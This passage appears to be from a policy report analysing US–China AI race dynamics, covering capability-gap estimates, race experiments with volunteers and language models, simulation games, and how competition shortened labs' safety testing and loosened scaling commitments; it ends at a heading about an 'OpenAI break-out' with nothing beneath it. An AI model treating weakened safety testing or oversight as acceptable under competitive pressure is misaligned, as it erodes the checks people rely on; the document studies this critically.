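The main objection to this proposal is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. A state would have to recognise a bid for dominance early enough to stop it, which is hard because military and civilian AI look much alike and progress may be gradual. It might act too late for the threat to work, or so early that it bombs an ordinary commercial data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. The threat would also push states to hide their projects or spread them over many sites, and a hidden project is harder to deter or include in any later agreement.

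## What the United States and China believe about each other

In a trust dilemma, a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A state that wrongly expects its rival to race will race itself, which may give the rival a reason to race.

### How a mistaken belief can start a race

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself lead its rival to feel less safe and take similar steps, even if neither is an aggressor.

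Suppose that the United States and China face a trust dilemma in which each should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Both governments would in fact hold back, but neither can be sure that the other would. Beijing puts the chance that Washington would hold back at 60 percent, then sees American companies building enormous data centres. Beijing thinks a government set on racing would allow this 90 percent of the time, and one that only wanted economic growth would allow it 50 percent of the time. It should therefore lower its estimate to (0.6 × 0.5)/(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 45 percent. Because this is less than half, Beijing speeds up. Washington notices, lowers its own estimate in the same way and speeds up too, so each government can cite the other's conduct as proof that its distrust was justified.

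Military planners may go further and assume the worst, because they expect more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. A planner who believes that only a racing government would build such data centres will conclude from the same evidence that the rival will certainly not hold back. Officials can also accept great danger if the prize is large enough. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

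In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) treat talk of an AI race and an actual race as separate dangers. A race tempts developers to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. Talk of a race makes it harder to deliberate and cooperate, and it can start a race. For example, a president who has told voters that second place means defeat will find it hard to defend a six-month delay for testing. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to help find other ways of describing AI that would encourage countries to cooperate.

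They also accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. This makes the effect of the rhetoric hard to isolate. Governments that are already competing are more likely to talk about a race, so the talk may result from competition as well as contribute to it.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

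The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began partly as a race against Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get the bomb first. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger in August 1939. The fear was reasonable, but in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. German physicists spent the remaining years trying to build a small reactor. The United States did not know this and put more than 100,000 people to work on its own bomb.

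In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany, which had largely dropped out of the race, was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the American bomb project to deter Hitler, left soon afterwards, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. By then American leaders wanted the bomb to end the war with Japan and justify the roughly $2 billion spent on it, and some hoped it would give them influence over the Soviet Union. After Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority, and the United States then had an active rival.

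The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a more complete mistake. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. They based their estimates largely on what Soviet factories could produce, because they did not know what Soviet leaders had ordered. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. President Eisenhower doubted it existed, partly because of secret photographs from spy planes, but he would not publish them.

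Satellite photographs helped to settle whether there was a missile gap. Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was none. In September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missiles, which was still too high, since there were only four. The United States nevertheless went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

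In both cases the programme continued after the original fear turned out to be wrong, because by then it had other supporters and uses. But states can also underestimate a rival. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

A false belief about AI would probably last longer than the false belief in a missile gap did. Satellites could photograph Soviet launch sites, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A photograph of a data centre doesn't show how good the models inside it are or what they are for.

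### What each government wants and what it suspects

American officials openly describe AI as a race. The White House called its July 2025 strategy "Winning the Race", and the Trump administration's declared aim is "global AI dominance". According to Rendall and colleagues, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Trump as saying in September 2026 that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. It also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, as saying that month that losing the lead would be a "national security threat". Such remarks leave the prize vague. It could be larger export earnings, stronger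 armed forces or control of a superintelligence, and each of these would justify a different amount of risk.

China's official plans put more weight on using AI. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But the China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and instead wanted a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also suggests that superintelligence is not the government's main goal, because its targets measure adoption. It calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

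Public plans and speeches are weak evidence of secret intentions. At the White House in September, Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported, but a leader can say this whatever he intends. Kyle Chan noted that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI for attack and defence. Some Chinese companies also have more ambitious goals than those in the government's plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of developing superintelligence.

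Each side suspects that the other's seemingly harmless conduct is strategic. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation into Chinese open-weight models. It found that American businesses already used the models widely because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It also concluded that China was distributing them, with support from state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The committee chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telephone networks bought because it was affordable and later had to remove at great expense.

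The comparison is reasonable as a warning about dependence, but it doesn't establish what Chinese developers intend. A company that is behind and has little money for marketing can attract users by giving its model away, whatever its government wants. State support and commercial motives can also coexist, so evidence of one would not rule out the other.

Beijing is just as suspicious of American calls for caution. Amodei proposed a slowdown on the condition that American companies keep their lead over China. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that AI governance should not become a tool "to lock in existing technological advantages". Global Times is a state newspaper, so its choice of experts shows what position Beijing wants to take, but not whether Xin is right about American motives. Still, a safety proposal that explicitly preserves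 one side's lead is bound to look like containment to the other. Restraint can therefore also worsen a security dilemma if a rival sees it as a trap.

### Competition over models, adoption and chips

The United States and China compete in frontier models, in the use of AI across the economy, and in chips and computing power. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another.

Most of the competition in frontier models is between companies. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could hurt American companies without being the best model. A customer might prefer a model that was nearly as good, cost 40 percent less and could run on the customer's own computers. This threatens the prices that American companies charge, and therefore the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The contest fits the definition of a race because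 a company loses sales when its rival catches up.

The wider use of AI is less like a race. If Chinese hospitals start reading X-rays with AI, American hospitals can still do the same. *Stanford's AI Index*, a yearly compilation of data, found that China installed industrial robots at nine times the American rate and had an advantage in energy infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Robot installations are an imperfect measure of AI use, because China has a huge manufacturing industry and many factory robots need little AI. A country that adopts AI faster may still become richer and militarily stronger over time, which gives its rival some reason to worry but much less reason to skip a safety test now.

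The American advantage is largest in chips and computing. The AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private investment in AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference in total spending because it leaves out government money, which plays a larger part in China. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, a comparison more relevant to training frontier models. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that, according to analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, American developers rely on plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese developers use computing power sparingly and lose some performance as a result.

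China's small build-up might reflect a preference for spreading AI through the economy, but American export controls also prevent China from buying as many advanced chips as it would like. The size of the build-up therefore doesn't show whether Beijing is racing, because a government racing with all the chips it could get might look much like one that was not racing.

### How far China is behind

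The capability gap between the two countries is measured in either test scores or time. A score gap is the difference between the scores of each country's best model on the same tests. A time gap is the time since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The time gap is usually more informative for a race because it roughly indicates how long a leader could pause, whereas a three-point score gap may be trivial or enormous depending on the test.

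Percentage estimates of the gap are particularly confusing. The 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, which it called a record low. In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 percent and also called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These figures cannot form a single trend, because a gap that had already shrunk to 2.7 percent could not later reach a record low of 6 percent.

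Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is more consistent because it combines more than 50 tests into one scale. On this index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from SCSP, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then rose to 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. According to Epoch AI, a gap of 8 points between closed and open-weight models corresponded to about four months in early 2026. At that rate, 5 points would be about two and a half months.

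CAISI, the US government's testing centre, runs its own tests and gives each model a single ability score based on the tasks it solves, correcting for each task's difficulty. Some school examinations are scored in a similar way. In CAISI's joint work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 200-point lead means about 3.2 times the odds. If the weaker model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 200 points ahead should solve about 76 percent of them.

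CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model it put eight months behind in April, with nine tests in five areas and found it similar in level to OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Digital Today. In July CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind at cyber tasks.

| Measurement | What it compares | Chinese lag |
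|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the first proprietary model to reach its score | 93 days |
| SCSP, October 2026 | Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index | 5 points, or roughly 2.5 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models of similar ability | About 6 months, or 4 in cyber tasks |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models of similar ability | About 8 months |

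Raschka's 93 days is probably the best measurement for late 2026, because it is the most recent and is expressed in time. An October ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis also points to a small gap, with Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world and three points behind the best American model, as Park (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격*, a Korean news article. If China has a better model whose weights are not public, the national gap is smaller than 93 days. But open-weight models have lagged nearly twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones, so the true gap may be about three to six months. It could be larger still if American companies have much better models that they haven't released.

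The reaction to Kimi K3 shows how quickly people can misjudge this gap. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios wrote that China had "erased" the American lead and quoted an analyst who expected "some code red". A week after the release, British and American government testers published their first results. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the best American models took complete control of their target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cited this assessment to dispute Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models.

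Those tests covered only cyber skills, and K3 was stronger elsewhere. The AI newsletter Interconnects judged that the US lead had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Unlike the missile gap, the exaggeration of China's progress met with contrary evidence within a week, largely because outsiders could test the model once Moonshot had released it, which they can't do with a secret project.

Knowing exactly how far Chinese models trail American ones would not settle how long the United States could safely slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what China could achieve with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States. Chinese developers get some of their capability through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused four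 Chinese companies of taking part in at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. SCSP cautions that these are one company's allegations, and that test scores cannot separate copying from China's own engineering. If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did, but if it matters little, a three-month lead could disappear in about three months.

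### Is it a race at all?

Paul Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, disputed the idea of an "AI arms race" in *Killer Apps* (2019). He argued that the real danger for each country was the fear of falling behind, rather than falling behind itself, because that fear would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. He has since added that military spending on AI is too small a share of defence budgets to count as an arms race in the usual sense. An essay from the same think tank, *The Algorithms of August* (2018), compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine and predicted many overlapping arms races among many countries, rather than one between the United States and China.

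ÓhÉigeartaigh has gone further since his work with Cave, and Rendall and colleagues cite his conclusion that American actors have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to build superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would gain from less regulation and more public support. This resembles the Air Force's high missile estimates, although an interested party can also be right. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy or the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

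Chinese official outlets reject the language of a race, but they use it when it suits them. The state magazine Beijing Review published Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), which argues that such language is "not politically neutral" because American companies use it to win support for data centres and light regulation. Eleven days later, China Daily celebrated the narrowing gap. Beijing has a practical reason to object to the word, because a country that wants to buy advanced chips gains if sellers see it as a partner in development rather than an opponent.

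The two countries are in a race if each one's pace depends on the other's, even if neither is seeking superintelligence, and there is good evidence for that dependence. American politicians cite China when they argue against slowing down. In July, Anthropic responded to Chinese progress by calling for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Paraná himself describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the gap between the two countries' models was "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*), which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

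The word "race" therefore describes the contest in frontier models and chips fairly well, but it is a poor description of how AI spreads through the economy. There is little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. If it is not, Beijing would give up less by accepting limits on the most powerful systems than many American officials assume, because factories and hospitals can benefit from models well behind the frontier. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States already is. The title of the White House's own strategy could encourage that belief.

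## What experiments and simulation games show

Researchers cannot rerun the rivalry between the United States and China with different beliefs or a smaller prize, so they have put volunteers, experts and AI models into artificial races, where they can record every choice and change the rules.

### A race between pairs of volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers who each ran an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing what the other would do. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end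 won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

A winner that had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in a third of its rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. The loser always kept its earnings from the rounds.

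The table gives a player's expected points, according to the paper's formulas, if both players make the same choice in every round of an average race of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whether the rival chooses Safe or Unsafe, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, players who had to stick to one choice would be in a trust dilemma, because each would do best to match the other.

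But the players could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which made restraint harder to sustain. Against a rival that always chose Safe, one Unsafe round was enough to win by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60 percent and nine rounds, the chance of a setback was then less than 7 percent. The player could expect about 103 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe and sharing the prize.

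### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, recording them before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the rate was about 56 percent in both groups from the second round onwards. They also expected a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand with a choice of lotteries, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

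The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing the first results, and its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is only just statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it is not significant in regressions that account for the players' backgrounds and their playing in pairs. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of this group but 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

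In exploratory analyses that they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han used 2,888 decisions by 338 players and found that people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. In a level race, a player who has just chosen Safe might, for example, choose Unsafe half the time if the opponent had also chosen Safe. According to the main regression, the same player would choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time if the opponent had chosen Unsafe.

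In the preregistered regression, which accounts for each pair's own underlying tendency to choose Unsafe, the figure is only 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than responses to the opponent's latest move.

The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 26 percent lower for each step they were ahead. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. When players had just chosen Unsafe, those with a larger lead were slightly more likely to choose it again. In a simpler regression that assumes a lead has the same effect in every situation, players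 who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, though not reliably.

### Whether competition caused the risk-taking

Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without one. But the payoffs show that rivalry created most of the incentive to do so. Suppose a lone player were guaranteed the 100 points and earned 1 point for each Safe round and 2.4 for each Unsafe round. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, this player could expect 109 points by always choosing Safe and 103 by choosing Unsafe once. Against a rival that always chose Safe, choosing Unsafe once would raise the player's expected points from 59 to 103.

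However, people may not respond to incentives this way. The players behaved almost the same whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, which suggests that many were not calculating closely. If people playing alone also chose Unsafe half the time, the likely explanation would be confusion or a liking for gambles, not competition.

Older tournament experiments supply part of the missing comparison because they varied the competition itself. Reviewing this work, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they had little chance of winning. This is better evidence that competition causes risk-taking, although the effect also varied with the rules of the contest, the players' sex and their earlier wins and losses. Few of these experiments resembled a technology race, in which a risky choice brings faster progress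 and the danger builds from round to round. A patent-race experiment that Daniel Zizzo published in 2002 did have repeated rounds and uncertain progress, but the worst outcome in a patent race is usually losing the money invested.

The danger in the AI race experiment also fell only on the player who took the risk, and a player who lost the race was safe even after choosing Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player facing a rival that always chose Unsafe could choose Safe once, then match the rival and finish half a step behind. That would earn 16.6 points with no risk, compared with an expected 6.8 for matching the rival from the start. If the winner of a race to superintelligence lost control of it, coming second would not protect a country. Shared danger could make players more careful, because losing would no longer be safe, or less careful, because their own restraint would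 not protect them from a reckless rival.

Governments also differ from volunteers who play for about 20 minutes and earn a few pounds. They have advisers, spies and time to negotiate, but their leaders may be risking other people's lives. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that unsafe conduct can spread from one rival to another, as it would in a trust dilemma. It does not show how much of that conduct results from competition, or that states would behave the same way.

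### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), again including Han, had seven AI models play the same game and recorded 60 sequences of choices for each. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The human players averaged 56 percent.

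GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but it seemed to decide differently. The opponent's previous move was by far the best predictor of a human player's next move, but it was a poor predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 reacted mainly to the stakes, choosing Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. This was closer to the best strategy given the payoffs than anything the human groups did.

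Pham and colleagues told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, using a six-step scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, by contrast, measured taste for gambling was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

A model can also give sensible-looking answers without understanding the game. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the game's cover story but not its rules, the model's rate of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. The larger models may understand the game much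 better, but their sensitivity to instructions is still a problem for using them as substitutes for governments.

Races with more players did not clearly support the theory that more rivals lead to more haste. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 percent of the time in all three cases. This is a poor test of Gan's model, though, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players.

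Simulated international crises are similarly hard to interpret. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which eight AI agents played countries during a 14-day crisis and chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. Their decisions to escalate followed no predictable pattern. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts another simulation, in which two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war in the first two runs. Its designers had expected escalation because of earlier studies, and had given one side new tactical nuclear weapons before the second run. Neither simulation involved a technology race, but their different results are a reason not to draw conclusions about states from a single set-up.

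### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games use people who know more about governments than most online volunteers do, but they are much less controlled than laboratory experiments. The best-known game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game that lasts four to five hours and typically has four teams, which represent governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The teams decide what to research and how to treat one another, and a moderator decides the outcome, sometimes by rolling dice. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to make a much shorter version had failed. He and his colleagues also built an online version but found in-person games more instructive.

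*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher and three colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Teams repeatedly reached international agreements on AI but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was often crucial, since a team that cannot protect its best model may lose its lead if the model is stolen. Unexpected crises could also change a game's direction. The facilitators concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

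These conclusions match much of the theory, but the match is weaker support than it appears, because the people who design and run such games often know the theory. If the rules make hasty AI projects dangerous, games without cooperation will tend to end badly whoever is playing. The facilitators' impressions also don't come from a controlled comparison of games with and without a race. The 43 games share the same basic assumptions, so they are not independent tests of those assumptions.

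The course of a simulation game can depend heavily on the moderator's judgement. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That judgement is plausible, because a China that could no longer buy advanced chips would have less to lose from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. But another moderator might have ruled that the embargo slowed China's military or brought Beijing to the negotiating table, and the rest of the game would have gone differently.

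Players bring their own assumptions. Someone who has read about AI races for years may act out the race they have read about, and players can impose an embargo without any real company losing sales. Still, the designers do not settle everything in advance. Axios lists among the game's lessons that AI "can take wildly diverging paths". The games are most useful for finding moves that a simple payoff table leaves out, such as secretly breaking an agreement or wiping out a lead through theft. How often these moves occur in the games does not show how often they would occur in reality.

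### A simulated National Security Council

RAND's exercises more closely resemble how a government would face the problem. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which participants advised the American president, guided by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support.

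The participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about how far to go. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. People who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

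This split fits the theory that the choice between racing and restraint depends on how the danger compares with the prize. All the participants had the same news about China, so the news alone did not determine their recommendations. However, those who already favoured a deal with Beijing may have been more inclined to stress the safety risks. RAND did not assign beliefs at random, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of participants' beliefs from the effect of their politics.

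The scenario also assumed that China was racing to AGI, which is disputed. All six runs included the Chinese programme, so they do not show what the same people would have advised without it. The participants noticed how much depended on claims they could not check. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a company or a foreign programme had reached AGI, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

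## What competition has done to companies' safety practice

Companies leave a record of release dates, safety reports and published policies. That record would prove that competition made a company less careful only if it showed that a rival's progress led the company to hurry and that hurrying reduced its safety work. In most reported cases, there is evidence for only part of this.

### Shorter tests

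The most complete case is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Seetharaman (2024), in The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, reported that executives wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference. They gave safety researchers nine days to test it, which left no time to double-check the results. OpenAI presented the model the day before the conference. This account links a rival's plans to shorter testing, but it relies on unnamed insiders, and OpenAI denied cutting corners.

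It is less clear that the hurry made the product more dangerous. According to the same insiders, a further analysis after the release found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. But OpenAI later published a "medium" rating for persuasion, and its policy allowed the release of models with that rating, so a longer test might not have stopped the launch.

Testing times later shortened further. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, Financial Times, 2025) reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. METR, one of the outside evaluators, confirmed that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. The cut is well documented, but the Financial Times attributed it to competitive pressure in general, not to a particular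 rival's release.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". On 2 February OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published its safety report more than three weeks later. Altman's remark is good evidence that competition from DeepSeek made OpenAI hurry. But he did not say which releases he meant, so the late safety report could have had another cause.

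### Late and missing reports

Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a safety report in August.

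The dates are undisputed, but they do not establish that competition caused the delays. No American law required such reports at the time, and a company may put off publishing one because it is short of staff or expects criticism. A late report also does not prove that the tests were late or poor, and Google said it had tested Gemini before releasing it. Still, rivals have less reason to believe that a company took care if they cannot read its safety report.

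### What companies promise if a rival goes ahead

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes the unusual promise that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

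The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Two companies that both kept this promise to stay stricter than the other could not undercut each other. But a third company that had made no such promise could lead both to weaken their safeguards towards its own level.

Anthropic has changed its policy more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This commitment was never quite unconditional, because since October 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

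In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the general promise to pause. The company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic says took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

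This is the clearest case of a company naming competition as its reason for loosening a commitment. Anthropic's policy states that the situation the company fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, not in response to a particular release, and in a trust dilemma such an expectation is enough to end restraint.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in some situations. The promise covers models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

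| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
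| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a company faces the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals' models already pose similar dangers, it must explain the comparison in a published risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve that report.

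*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, judged it better for a company to be honest about such limits than to make promises it would not keep. It also warned that other developers might use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own. If they did, Anthropic's response to its fear of careless rivals would have helped to make other developers less careful.

Anthropic has made other changes to its safety policy with no documented link to a rival. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to design the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to stop from stealing a model. It gave technical reasons for both, such as the small number of employees who could carry out such a theft. Some changes have strengthened the policy. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust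 gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report (Anthropic, 2026). Counting every revision as a response to competition would exaggerate competition's effect.

### Tighter controls after the OpenAI break-out

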